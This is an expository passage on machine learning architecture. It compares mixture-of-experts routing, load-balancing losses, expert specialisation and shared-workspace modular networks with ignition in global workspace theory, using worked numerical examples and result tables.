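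Expert choice resembles entry to a workspace more closely than ordinary routing does, because tokens compete for a limited number of places. But they compete separately for each expert, so a layer with 256 experts has 256 separate sets of winners. And a token that no expert selects remains in the residual stream, where the next attention layer can read it as easily as any other token.

### Balancing the load

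The favouritism that Shazeer and colleagues observed in routers has two costs, according to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026). The popular experts become bottlenecks, since the other chips have to wait for them, and the neglected ones learn too little. The common remedy is an auxiliary loss, a second quantity that training tries to reduce alongside the errors on the task:

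L = L_task + λn (f₁P₁ + … + fₙPₙ).

Here fᵢ is the fraction of assignments that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and λ sets the weight given to balance. With eight experts in perfectly even use, every f and P is 1/8, and n times the sum equals 1. If expert 7 were one of the two experts chosen for every token, it would receive half the assignments. If it also had half the probability and the other seven shared the rest equally, the value would be about 2.3.

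The fractions fᵢ come from hard choices and supply no gradient, so the loss acts through the probabilities. For a batch of T tokens, its derivative with respect to the probability of expert i for any single token is

λn fᵢ / T.

This expression includes the expert's popularity but no information about the token. A decisive word and a comma therefore put the same pressure on the router to avoid crowded experts. The auxiliary loss does not reward the router for giving important tokens more experts or for rejecting unimportant ones.

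*LoRA-Mixer* (2025) proves that a closely related loss, the sum of the squares of the Pᵢ, has its only minimum where all experts have the same average probability, and concludes that such losses hinder specialisation. But equal averages are compatible with full specialisation. If each of eight experts took a different eighth of the tokens with complete confidence, the loss would be at its minimum. The conflict arises when the natural groups of tokens differ in size. If half of a text is code, for example, the loss still penalises sending the code experts more than their share. This conflict occurs in practice. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that a small λ left the load uneven and a large one made the model worse.

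That paper proposed an alternative, which DeepSeek adopted. Each expert gets a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when selecting the top k but leaves out when computing the weights. After each batch, the bias goes down by a small fixed step for every overloaded expert and up by the same step for every underloaded one. Suppose expert 7 has been overloaded so often that its bias has fallen to −1.0, while the bias of the underloaded expert 8 has risen to 0.4 and the others are at zero. For "bank", the adjusted scores of experts 3, 7 and 8 are now 1.8, 1.2 and 1.4, so expert 8 replaces expert 7, even though expert 7 was the best match. The weights for experts 3 and 8 come from their original scores of 1.8 and 1.0 and are about 0.69 and 0.31.

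The adjustment is slow. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a step of 0.001, so a bias needs at least 1,000 training steps to reach −1.0. These models also use a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), which trained a model on brain scans, found that fixed steps did not keep the load balanced, so it made each step proportional to the imbalance.

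Kimi K3 uses a newer method, quantile balancing, which Su introduced in *MoE World Tour*. It calculates the right bias directly. For each token and each expert, it works out how large a bias would just get that expert into the top k. In the original example without biases, the third-highest score is 1.0, so expert 4, with 0.9, would need slightly more than 0.1, and expert 7 could have its score lowered by almost 1.2 and still be selected. With eight experts and k = 2, each expert should receive a quarter of the tokens, so its bias is set just high enough to get it into the top k for a quarter of them. Neitemeier and colleagues show that such biases yield the highest total score among all assignments in which every token gets exactly k experts and every expert gets the same number of tokens. These conditions rule out selecting tokens by importance, since no token may have more experts than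 another and none may be left out.

A router can balance the load on its experts over a whole training step without balancing it at every moment. Neitemeier and colleagues trained models with 256 experts, six of them active, and measured the load on the busiest expert in the least balanced layer. With their exact version of quantile balancing, this expert received 1.7 times its even share over a training step of many texts, but 6.4 times its share within one of the small batches that a group of chips processes together. Adding a correction to the gradients lowered the small-batch figure to about 4.5. The router can thus still respond strongly to the current text, as long as the differences cancel out over many texts. These numbers come from one model size and one random starting point.

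### What experts specialise in

A global workspace presupposes specialised modules, and the name "expert" suggests that these networks specialise in subjects such as medicine or law. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether they do. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes one camp that sees experts for broad domains and another that sees mostly experts for surface features, such as particular words or grammatical patterns. The camps also disagree about what individual studies found. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) says that Mixtral, a model with eight experts, has experts for language families and for code, whereas *The Expert Strikes Back* counts the Mixtral paper as evidence for surface features.

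Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile the two views by looking inside the experts. An expert consists of many neurons. Each neuron computes a number a from the token's vector and adds a times its own fixed vector w to the expert's output. The study rates the importance of a neuron for a domain as

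√(Σ (g a)²) × ‖w‖,

where the sum runs over all tokens of that domain's sample texts, g is the weight of the neuron's expert (zero when the expert loses) and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The researchers did this for six models and nine groups of texts, which covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Each group contained 128 documents, which they split into two halves.

They then compared the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer. Two halves of the same group shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, depending on the model, and different groups shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random sets would share about 6 per cent. Averaged over several cut-offs, two samples in the same format shared more than 60 per cent of their top neurons, but multiple-choice questions and free text about the same subject shared only 35 per cent.

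Domains therefore have their own neurons, but these neurons do not fill whole experts. In five of the six models, 13 to 18 per cent of the experts held a disproportionate number of a given domain's exclusive neurons, and in the sixth 23 per cent did. These experts' share of the router's assignments was 4 to 26 percentage points higher on texts from that domain than on other texts. But the same experts also processed texts from other domains, which explains why a study of routing alone may find no clear boundaries.

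The measure includes the router's weight, so a neuron in a frequently chosen expert scores high partly because the router chose that expert. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran, the correlation between an expert's neurons and its routing preferences fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38. It remained positive in all six models, so the link is real but modest.

*The Expert Strikes Back* describes experts as specialising in narrow tasks rather than subjects. In its case studies, some early experts rejoin pieces of words, experts in the middle layers handle syntax, deeper ones retrieve domain knowledge, and late ones enforce formatting rules. Similarly, the image experts in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) divided pictures by visual features, such as the orientation of a pencil, rather than by human-assigned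 labels.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) studied how experts' specialisation relates to routing in very small artificial models, where the researchers could see which input features each expert represented cleanly. Across 1,000 experts for each of two initialisation methods, the more specialised experts generally ran less often on arbitrary inputs, but their use rose much more than other experts' did when one of their features was present. The one exception was an expert with four such features, whose use dropped.

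Specialisation may stay incomplete partly because of the router's input. Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Magnitude* that structure common to all tokens dominates the vectors the router scores. Their router compares each token with a running average of the layer's vectors and scores experts by the difference. The resulting boundaries between experts followed linguistic structure more closely, and average accuracy on nine reasoning tests rose by 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. Training can also aim for separable experts directly. The research institute Ai2 reports that its model EMO comes close to its full performance on a given task with only 12.5 per cent of its experts.

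### How stable the choice is

If tiny changes in the input often changed which experts were selected, routing would be a poor basis for any stable content. *L2R* (2026) tested this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the routers' input vectors. With a standard linear router, the top expert stayed the same in 97.4 per cent of cases. The sets of eight experts selected before and after the noise was added had an average overlap of 0.968. This is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, so changing one of the eight gives 7/9, or 0.78. If no set lost more than one expert, about one set in seven changed. The top choice was much more stable than the full set, as expected if the last places often go to near-ties.

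Stability also depends on the router's design. A version that first compressed the token's vector into a few dimensions kept its top expert in only 67 per cent of cases. The same version reached 98 per cent with a scoring function that limits the size of the scores.

*FaceMoE* (2026) makes a similar claim on weaker evidence. Its face-recognition model has three experts, and each still processed between 32 and 35 per cent of the tokens under three kinds of adversarial noise, which is designed to mislead the model. These totals would stay the same even if every token switched experts, as long as the switches cancelled out, and load balancing tends to keep them near one third in any case.

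Routing an input to a different expert does more damage when the experts are more specialised. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model and finds that specialised experts do better than a single network as long as noisy inputs still reach the right expert, but can do worse when noise sends them to the wrong one.

During training, the choice of experts can amplify disturbances. *DeepSeek-V4* traces sudden jumps in the error to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing appeared to make worse. The developers broke this cycle by using a slightly older copy of the network's parameters to choose the experts and the current parameters for everything else. They don't yet know why this works. This amplification builds up over training steps, as the parameters change, and not while the finished model processes a token.

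Within a single pass through the network, the experts selected for a token stay only partly the same from one layer to the next. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured this overlap after matching corresponding experts across layers, since their numbering is arbitrary. The overlap was about 48 per cent with independent routers and about 79 per cent with a design that restricts the paths a token can take. An ordinary router keeps no record of earlier choices, unlike a router in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) that also reads a separate state carried from layer to layer. The 48 per cent overlap must therefore come from what successive layers have in common, above all the token's own vector.

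## How modules compete to write to shared slots

An expert layer selects the modules that process a token. A shared-workspace network also selects modules, but the selected modules write to a small memory that every module reads. This design developed from an earlier modular network that selected modules but had no shared memory.

### Recurrent independent mechanisms

A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries a state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) divided this state among several modules, each with its own parameters. They reasoned that many processes in the world run independently most of the time. For example, two bouncing balls affect each other only when they collide, so separate modules could track them and would rarely need to communicate.

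At each step, every module forms a query from its state and compares it with keys for the current input. The input includes a null element, a row of zeros. A module whose query matches little in the input puts most of its softmax weight on the null element. The network updates the k modules that put the least weight on the null element and leaves the states of the others unchanged.

Suppose four modules give the null element weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. With k = 2, the two modules with the lowest weights update. If the input then goes blank and the weights rise to 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, the same two modules still update. The null element resembles the empty option in some top-k rules, but it is used only to rank the modules and can't take one of the k places.

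The active modules then communicate through attention. Each compares its query with the keys of all modules, active or not, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to its own state. An inactive module can therefore supply information it stored long ago but cannot receive any, whereas a global workspace would make a message available to every module.

Leaving some modules unchanged helped the network remember. In one test, it had to reproduce a short sequence after a stretch of blank steps. It was trained with 50 blank steps and still copied the sequence without error after 200, whether two, three or four of its six modules were active at a time. LSTMs, a standard type of recurrent network, failed badly at 200 steps, and a transformer also got worse.

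Results were less consistent in a second test, in which the networks classified handwritten digits that they received pixel by pixel. They were trained on 14 × 14 images and tested on both that size and larger ones. On 19 × 19 images, accuracy was 56.2 per cent with all six modules active, 73.4 per cent with four and 43.1 per cent with five, so selection helped at k = 4 but hurt at k = 5. These are averages of only three runs, so some of the unevenness may be due to chance.

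Goyal, Lamb and colleagues also tested the network with parts removed. Removing communication between modules lowered performance on both the copying and digit tasks. Removing the competition for input lowered performance substantially on Atari video games, although the network still did better than an LSTM.

### One step of the shared workspace

Goyal and colleagues replaced the messages between pairs of modules with a few shared slots. This reduces computation. With 100 modules, communication between all pairs takes 10,000 comparisons, whereas writing to eight slots and reading from them takes about 1,600. More important for global workspace theory, every module now reads the slots, including modules that lost the competition to write.

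The method works with recurrent modules and with transformers, where each token position counts as a module. In the recurrent version, each step has four parts. Goyal and colleagues illustrate the general idea with driving. A similar example is a car with four modules: one follows the lane markings, one responds to sounds, one detects pedestrians and one operates the radio. The car is drifting towards the edge of its lane, and another driver honks.

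The network first chooses the writers. Each module i forms a query qᵢ from its previous state, and the network compares this query with the keys K of the current input Z:

sᵢ = softmax(qᵢKᵀ / √d),

where d is the length of a key. The k modules with the strongest attention to the input win. Here k = 2, and the lane and sound modules win. They update their states with what they have read from the input,

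aᵢ = sᵢZV,

where V is a matrix of learned numbers. The pedestrian and radio modules keep their old states for now.

The slots then take in new material. Let M be a matrix with one row for each slot, and let A contain the readings aᵢ of the winners. The network stacks the two into a single list of candidates, R = [M; A], and computes

M̃ = softmax(MW₁(RW₂)ᵀ / √d) RW₃.

The learned matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ produce the queries, keys and values. The queries come from the slots, so a slot's current content affects what it takes in. Suppose there are two slots, and the first slot's scores are 2.0 for the lane reading, 1.5 for the sound reading, 1.0 for its own old content and 0 for the other slot. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.47, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.06. The result M̃ is only a proposal for the new content.

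Two gates determine how much of the proposal enters the slot and how much of the old content stays:

M_new = I × tanh(M̃) + F × M_old.

The multiplication is entry by entry. The input gate I and the forget gate F contain numbers between 0 and 1, and tanh squeezes each entry of the proposal to between −1 and 1. If an entry of the slot was 0.5, the proposal is 0.8, the input gate is 0.9 and the forget gate is 0.3, the new entry is 0.9 × tanh(0.8) + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.75. The gates don't have to add up to one, so a slot can keep all its old content and still add something new. Whether a slot could sustain its content by itself, as ignited neurons do, depends largely on these gates.

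The network computes the gates from

I = sigmoid((X̄ + tanh(M_old))W₄) and F = sigmoid((X̄ + tanh(M_old))W₅),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and X̄ is an average over the processed inputs of all modules. This average includes the modules that lost. The pedestrian module can't write anything to the slots at this step, but its input can still affect how far they change. The hard cut-off thus blocks a loser's content without removing all of its influence.

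Finally, every module reads. Module i compares a query from its current state with a key from each slot, turns the scores into softmax weights cᵢ₁ to cᵢₘ, and adds the weighted values of the m slots to its state:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + cᵢ₁v₁ + … + cᵢₘvₘ.

The radio module reads the same two slots as the lane module, but it might take 80 per cent of its mixture from the second slot while the lane module takes 80 per cent from the first. This could let the radio module turn the music down when the other driver honks. The read therefore broadcasts the slots to all modules, though trained modules may not use what they read.

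### A hard competition and a soft one

The recurrent version has two competitions. In the hard one, modules compete for permission to write, and the losers get a weight of exactly zero in every slot. In the soft one, the winners' readings and the old slot contents compete for a share of each slot. Every winner gets a positive share, but it can be tiny.

A slot therefore holds a blend. In the driving example, the proposal for the first slot is 47 per cent lane, 29 per cent sound and 23 per cent old content, and the forget gate then adds more of the old content. The network excludes two modules but does not select a single winner. Two equally strong modules would mix half and half, whereas rival pictures alternate in a person's awareness.

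The softmax can give one candidate nearly all the weight. If one candidate's score exceeds another's by 5, it gets more than 99 per cent of their combined weight. Training may produce such gaps where they improve performance on a task, but the design does not enforce them. Even with k = 1, the one module that writes to a slot would still share it with the slot's old content.

The slots also don't have to hold different things. Each slot's weights add up to one separately, so the lane module could dominate both slots, leaving them with similar blends of the same material. A network with eight slots could therefore hold anywhere from one to eight distinct contents.

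The transformer version combines the two competitions. It scores token positions against the slots and applies the top-k softmax to those scores. A position writes to the workspace because it matches the slots' queries, so the current content of the workspace directly affects what enters next. In the recurrent version, the slots affect the choice of writers only indirectly, because modules read the slots at one step and form their queries from the resulting states at the next. In both versions, selection depends on the system's current state, which is one of Butlin and colleagues' four conditions for a workspace.

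### How many slots help

Goyal and colleagues argue that a narrow channel forces modules to specialise and to share only what matters. The most direct test of this varied the number of slots in SCOFF, another modular recurrent network, which had to predict the motion of bouncing balls. The segregation score in the table is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how cleanly the network assigns different balls to different slots. It is 1 for a perfect assignment and about 0 for a random one.

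| Slots | Segregation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

With five or eight slots, the network separated the balls far better than it did with messages between pairs of modules. With ten slots, most of this advantage disappeared, which supports the claim that extra capacity can hurt. But two slots were worse than no workspace. An intermediate number of slots therefore worked best, and the best number probably depends on the scene. These results don't show how many modules should be allowed to write to the slots.

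Other experiments compared networks with and without a workspace. In one, a transformer had to decide whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle. It divided each image into 256 patches, which communicated through only eight slots. This network learned faster than an ordinary transformer and reached higher accuracy.

Modules also seemed to specialise more when they communicated through a workspace. Goyal and colleagues trained networks to generate images of four handwritten digits, pixel by pixel. When a network's four modules communicated in pairs, one module was active for every pixel. When the same kind of network communicated through two slots, one module was active mainly for the central parts of the digits, another for the gaps between them and a third for the background above and below. The error on new images also fell, from 0.000050 to 0.000042.

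The Atari experiment tested whether learning carries over from one game to another. Networks of ten recurrent modules trained for 10 million steps on one of three games, such as Pong, and then for another 10 million on one of twelve others, such as Boxing. Across all 36 pairs, the workspace network performed a median of 1.13 times as well as the same network with pairwise messages on the first game, and 1.11 times as well on the second. Both networks use a hard top-k choice among their modules, so the improvement must come from how the modules communicate.

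A workspace narrows the channel between modules, gives their messages a common format, and adds a memory. To test the memory separately, Goyal and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Sort-of-CLEVR, which involves answering questions about pictures of coloured shapes. Normally the slots carry their content from each layer to the next. Resetting them at every layer made the network learn significantly more slowly. Some of the workspace's benefit therefore comes from keeping information, not just from restricting it.

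### Does the hard cut-off matter?

The experiment on CATER, a video dataset, compares hard and soft selection directly. Objects move about on a grid of 36 cells, and the network has to identify which cell contains a target object at the end of the video. Other objects sometimes cover the target, so the network has to track it while it is hidden. The transformer received each video as a sequence of ten positions and had eight slots. Under hard selection, only five of the ten positions could write to the slots.

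| Network | Correct cell | Correct cell among top five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 70.83% | 87.80% |
| Workspace, soft selection | 71.33% | 88.30% |
| Workspace, hard selection with k = 5 | 71.07% | 88.60% |

Soft selection was ahead by 0.26 percentage points on the first measure and hard selection by 0.30 on the second. Both differences are within the variation between runs, so the cut-off had no detectable effect. Even the workspace beat ordinary attention by only about half a point. But eight slots for ten positions is hardly a bottleneck, so a cut-off might matter more if hundreds of positions competed.

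Goyal and colleagues trained language models on WikiText-103, which contains more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Their design divides the vector at each token position among four modules, which share two slots. The version with hard selection, which chose two of the four modules, predicted new text better than the versions with soft selection or no workspace. But the selection also determined which modules could use attention to gather information from other positions. The improvement may therefore come from updating fewer modules, as in recurrent independent mechanisms, rather than from limiting which modules can write to the slots.

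*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that even soft competition is needed. Its small language models with a workspace answered 2,006 of 2,048 questions correctly when they learned how to weight each module's message, and 2,001 when every message had the same fixed weight. But the models had only four modules, so there was little to filter out.

### Slots that compete for inputs

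Slots can also compete for inputs. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) uses this competition to divide an image into objects without training labels. The network starts with random slots and a list of vectors that describe parts of the image. It computes a score between every part and every slot, as the shared workspace does, but applies softmax across the slots. The weights for each part add up to one, so a larger weight for one slot leaves less for the others.

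To see the difference, suppose part 1 scores 3 with slot A and 2 with slot B, while part 2 scores 1 with both.

| | Slot A: part 1 / part 2 | Slot B: part 1 / part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax across inputs (shared workspace) | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Softmax across slots (slot attention) | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.35 / 0.65 |

When the inputs compete, part 1 dominates both slots. When the slots compete, slot A gets 73 per cent of part 1 and slot B gets 27 per cent, while each gets half of part 2. The network then rescales the weights within each slot to add up to one. As a result, slot B consists mostly of part 2, even though part 1 has the higher score for that slot.

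Each slot uses its weighted average to update its content through a small recurrent network. Locatello and colleagues repeated the procedure for three rounds in training. Over these rounds, slots that start out slightly different can come to represent different objects. On CLEVR6, a set of images of simple 3D objects, the method had a segregation score of 98.8 out of 100, compared with 60.4 for a network that produced its slots with an ordinary feed-forward mapping.

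The competition in slot attention solves one problem of the shared workspace, that content may be duplicated, but it doesn't select content the way a global workspace does. Locatello and colleagues point out that the softmax across slots prevents the network from ignoring parts of the input. Slot attention therefore sorts the whole scene into groups, whereas most contents fail to enter a global workspace.

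The slots also don't send their contents to specialised modules. All of them share the same parameters, and in object discovery a decoder turns each slot separately into a part of the image. In the name of this "spatial broadcast decoder", "broadcast" means copying one slot to every location of an image grid. The number of slots isn't fixed either, since the network draws their starting values at random and can draw more. Locatello and colleagues trained a network with seven slots and tested it with eleven on images with more objects. Someone still has to choose the number in advance, a limitation that *MetaSlot* (2025) set out to remove.

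### The Associative Transformer

*Associative Transformer* (Sun, Ochiai and colleagues, 2023; presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025) returned to hard selection on a much larger scale. Its image classifier adds a "global workspace layer" to each transformer block, which pools the patches of all the images in a training batch. With 512 small images of 64 patches each, 32,768 patches compete, and the layer keeps the 512 with the highest attention weights, about 1.6 per cent. An extra loss encourages the selection to vary, much like load balancing in a mixture of experts.

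The slots change slowly during training and are then frozen. Each update keeps 90 per cent of a slot's old content, takes the other 10 per cent from the selected patches, and rescales the result. A slot therefore accumulates features from thousands of images. In the trained network, different slots responded to different regions of a picture.

The network reads from the memory using a Hopfield network, a type of associative memory in which stored patterns are attractors, meaning that similar states move towards them. Each patch moves towards the slots it resembles, and all patches read from the same slots. Sun, Ochiai and colleagues run only one step of this process to save computation, so a patch may end up as a mixture of several patterns instead of settling on one.

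They then removed one component at a time from a small version of the model and measured its average accuracy on three image tasks.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 79.70% |
| Slots reset at every pass through the training data | 79.12% |
| No loss for varied selection | 78.68% |
| No workspace layer | 77.40% |
| No hard selection | 73.75% |

Accuracy drops by almost six points without hard selection, which looks like the best evidence for it in any of these networks. But the soft version apparently did harm, since it also scores 3.65 points below the model without a workspace layer. A plausible reason is that a soft average over more than 32,000 patches from hundreds of unrelated images carries little useful information. The result shows that a cut-off can be essential when the pool of candidates is very large and mostly irrelevant, but not that one is needed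 among the parts of a single scene.

It is also unclear how much the layer helps the model process the current image. Sun, Ochiai and colleagues switched off the write attention during testing, so the model could only read what it had stored in training. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points on three classification tasks, by 1.4 points on pictures of cat and dog breeds, and by 1.7 points on questions about relations between objects. The memory seems to supply mostly general knowledge about images, whereas a global workspace holds what the system is currently processing.

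*Global Communication or Graph-Specific Memory?* (2026) found something similar in transformers that process graphs, which are networks of linked items. Many of these models write information from the graph into a shared memory and read it back. When the task always involved the same graph, the models did about as well if the memory's content was trained directly and nothing from the input was written to it. Higher accuracy with a shared memory is therefore weak evidence that modules exchange current information through it.

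Sun, Ochiai and colleagues also reimplemented the shared workspace of Goyal and colleagues. On the relational questions of Sort-of-CLEVR, their version answered 73.4 per cent correctly, compared with 51.8 per cent for a small standard vision transformer and 63.4 per cent for a large one, which agrees with the original finding. On the triangle task, however, it reached 91.7 per cent and the small standard transformer reached 99.5 per cent, which reverses the original order.

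Size explains only part of this. The workspace network had 2.2 million parameters and the small transformer had 14.9 million, but a larger workspace network, with 16.6 million, did even worse on triangles, at 81.8 per cent. The setups also differed in other ways, and Sun, Ochiai and colleagues were promoting a competing method. The advantage on relational questions is more convincing because it appeared in both studies and against a much larger transformer.

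### Agents, loops and phases

Other researchers have applied the shared workspace to groups of agents that learn to cooperate. In *Coordinating Policies Among Multiple Agents via an Intelligent Communication Channel* (2022), a "facilitator" with several memory slots collects information from all agents at each time step and produces a message that any of them can use. The slots keep their content throughout an episode. A penalty discourages the agents from relying too heavily on the message when they choose how to act, so information has to be useful enough to outweigh the penalty. In *Stateful active facilitator* (2022), the agents first compete for write access to a shared store, which filters out irrelevant information before sending the rest back to them. In both designs, the specialised processes are whole agents, each with its own view of the environment, and they could not access each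 other's observations without such a channel.

Some recent designs do not keep the contents of their slots from one run to the next. *Causal Latent Workspaces for Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a language model that runs the same transformer block four times. Before each run, it builds a new workspace from the current token vectors, and each position then reads a softmax mixture of the slots. Information can carry over between runs in the token vectors, but not in the workspace. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, resetting the slots at every layer slowed learning.

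*Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026) routes messages by phase instead of using slots and top-k selection. Each module has a phase, represented as a direction, and writes its message to a shared channel in that direction. It receives the part of the channel that lines up with its own phase, so two modules in phase communicate fully, while a message at right angles to the reader's phase contributes nothing. The modules' contents gradually change the phases, and so determine which modules can communicate at the next step. Because each module reads the channel according to its own phase, a message can be strong for one module and absent for another.

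## Is winning a top-k selection the same as ignition?

Top-k selection and ignition both end with a few winners and many losers. The simplest argument that they do the same job has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Ignition's function is all-or-none, exclusive admission. A content enters the workspace fully or not at all, and it keeps its rivals out.
2. Top-k selection gives all-or-none, exclusive admission. A candidate is in the top k or has a weight of exactly zero.
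3. Therefore, top-k selection does ignition's job.

The argument depends only on the permissive reading of ignition, on which neurons meet a general need in one way and a machine might meet it in another, so routers don't have to resemble the cortex. Someone who accepts that reading can still reject either premise.

### Admission by rank and admission by strength

The premise about top-k selection is most plausible when k is one. With a larger k, each candidate is still either selected or not, but the winners' weights are graded. Selection also becomes less exclusive as k grows. Kimi K3 selects 16 experts for each token, and the workspace in the CATER experiment admitted half of the positions.

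In global workspace theory, information kept out of the workspace can still have some influence. A masked number that nobody consciously sees, for example, can speed up a response. So the losers of a top-k selection can count as excluded even if their inputs affect the gates, as they do in a shared workspace.

A more serious problem is that "all-or-none" means different things in the two premises. In ignition, it means that activity fades if a content's strength is below a threshold and becomes intense if it is above. In top-k selection, it means that a candidate's weight depends on its rank, however strong or weak the candidate is. A top-1 gate always admits a lone candidate, whereas a faint vowel with no competitor may or may not trigger ignition in a listener's brain. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow unless admission by rank can substitute for admission by strength.

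### A unit that ignites

A small calculation shows how much the two differ. Heaney (2026), in *What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer*, restates the usual equations of the neuronal workspace before developing a quantum version of them. The activity x of each unit follows

τ dx/dt = −x + S(total input),

where τ sets the speed of change and S is a function that rises steeply around a threshold. The total input includes signals from other units, so active units can excite one another. If they do so strongly enough, the system has a stable low state and a stable high state. Ignition is the jump from the low state to the high one, which sustains itself after the stimulus has gone. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) also treats a threshold and an abrupt shift from local to widespread effects as defining features of ignition, and doesn't tie it to a fixed brain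 area.

A single unit that excites itself is enough to produce such a jump. Let S(u) = σ(10(u − 0.5)), where σ is the sigmoid function that the slot gates also use, and let time advance in steps of τ. The unit then follows

x → σ(10(x + I − 0.5)),

where I is the input from outside. The table shows its activity from a start at x = 0, with a weak input and with one twice as strong.

| | Input 0.10 | Input 0.20 |
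|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Step 5 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Step 9 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Step 10 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Step 11 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Long after the input ends | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Doubling the input raises the final activity more than fortyfold. The input of 0.20 directly causes only the first rise, to 0.05. Feedback from the unit's own activity produces the rest, slowly at first and then quickly. After the input ends, this feedback alone keeps the unit at 0.99.

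The low state disappears at a threshold input of I ≈ 0.181. There the curve of the update rule is tangent to the line on which x stays the same, so its slope, 10x(1 − x), equals 1, which gives x ≈ 0.113. By the same calculation, an active unit switches off only when the input falls below about −0.181. Between these two inputs both states are stable, and the unit's history determines which one it is in, an effect called hysteresis.

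The unit also reproduces two features of the brain simulation by Dehaene and Changeux. First, a stimulus has to last long enough. If the input of 0.20 ends after nine steps, activity has reached only 0.41 and fades. After ten steps, it has passed 0.5 and keeps rising without the input. An input of 0.30 needs only three steps. Second, earlier activity can decide the outcome when the input is close to the threshold. With an input of 0.17, a unit that starts at 0.15 falls to 0.07, while one that starts at 0.20 rises above 0.99.

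A top-1 gate treats the same inputs differently. It passes an input of 0.10 with full weight if the strongest rival is at 0.05, and it blocks an input of 0.20 if a rival is at 0.30. It takes one step in either case. When the input ends, the gate passes whatever is strongest at that moment and keeps no record of what won before.

### Rivals, noise and ties

Ignition also has to suppress competing contents. Suppose two such units, A and B, inhibit each other: each subtracts the other's activity from its own total input. A receives 0.30 and B receives 0.25. Either input would ignite its unit if the other unit were absent. When both are present, A reaches 0.99 after five steps and B falls below 0.001. A's small lead is therefore enough to exclude B, a result that a top-1 gate produces immediately.

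The difference appears when the inputs change. If A's input ends and B's rises to 1.0, A stays on and B stays off, although B now receives five times the input that would ignite it alone. A top-1 gate would switch to B at once. Ignition therefore protects the current winner for a while, which could help to explain why people miss the second of two items flashed in quick succession. (The toy units exaggerate this protection, since they never tire as neurons do.)

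Split responses distinguish top-k selection from ignition less clearly. Without noise, a gate always gives the same result for the same scores. With noise, its results can split much as the brain's responses do. Suppose A's lead over its strongest rival fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.1. A wins half the time when its average lead is 0, 84 per cent of the time when it is 0.1, and 98 per cent when it is 0.2. A's weight is always 0 or 1, and the variance of that weight falls from 0.25 at the tie to 0.13 and then 0.02. Sergent and colleagues found the same peak in variability in listeners.

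A peak in variability alone therefore can't distinguish ignition from a noisy comparison. The difference is in where the peak lies. If the rival's score rises by 1, the gate's peak also moves by 1, while a unit without rivals has its peak at a fixed strength. The listening experiment had no obvious rival, but one could treat the background noise as a candidate with its own score. The noise would then act like an empty option in a top-k rule, which does provide a threshold.

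| Property | Ignition | Top-k selection alone |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | A weak content fails even without rivals | The best k win, however weak they are |
| Amplification | Activity grows through feedback | The winner's weight rises in one step, without feedback |
| Persistence | Activity outlasts the input | The next choice starts afresh |
| Suppression of losers | Inhibition silences rivals and protects the winner for a while | Losers get exactly zero, but only for the current choice |
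| Split responses | The same weak stimulus either ignites or fades | Needs noise, and occurs at ties between candidates |

### Does ignition do more than admit?

These differences matter to the argument only if they are part of ignition's function. The argument's first premise reduces that function to admission to the workspace, and a defender could say that amplification, persistence and the other features are only how neurons achieve it.

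This reply works well for amplification. A signal in the brain has to excite neurons in distant areas, and a weak one may die out on the way. A computer can copy a vector to any number of places without loss, so if amplification only serves to get a content across the brain, a machine can do without it.

The reply works less well for persistence. VanRullen and Kanai describe deliberately combining several mental functions as slow and sequential, because attention has to bring in the relevant modules one after another. A person who sees a flooded river might name it, then recall last year's flood, then plan a detour. The content has to remain available throughout for the later modules to use it. So even on the permissive reading, part of a workspace's function is to hold content.

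A threshold also lets a system admit nothing when no input deserves attention, so it keeps what it already holds. A gate that must fill k slots at every step has to admit inputs even then, and the weakest of them may displace something useful.

A defender can fairly answer that empty options provide the threshold the gate lacks, and that slots or the residual stream provide the memory. But then the whole network does ignition's job, and the top-k choice does only part of it. Slots also come closer to ignition than the residual stream does, because only the winners' readings enter them. The residual stream keeps the vectors of losing tokens too, so persistence there doesn't distinguish what won.

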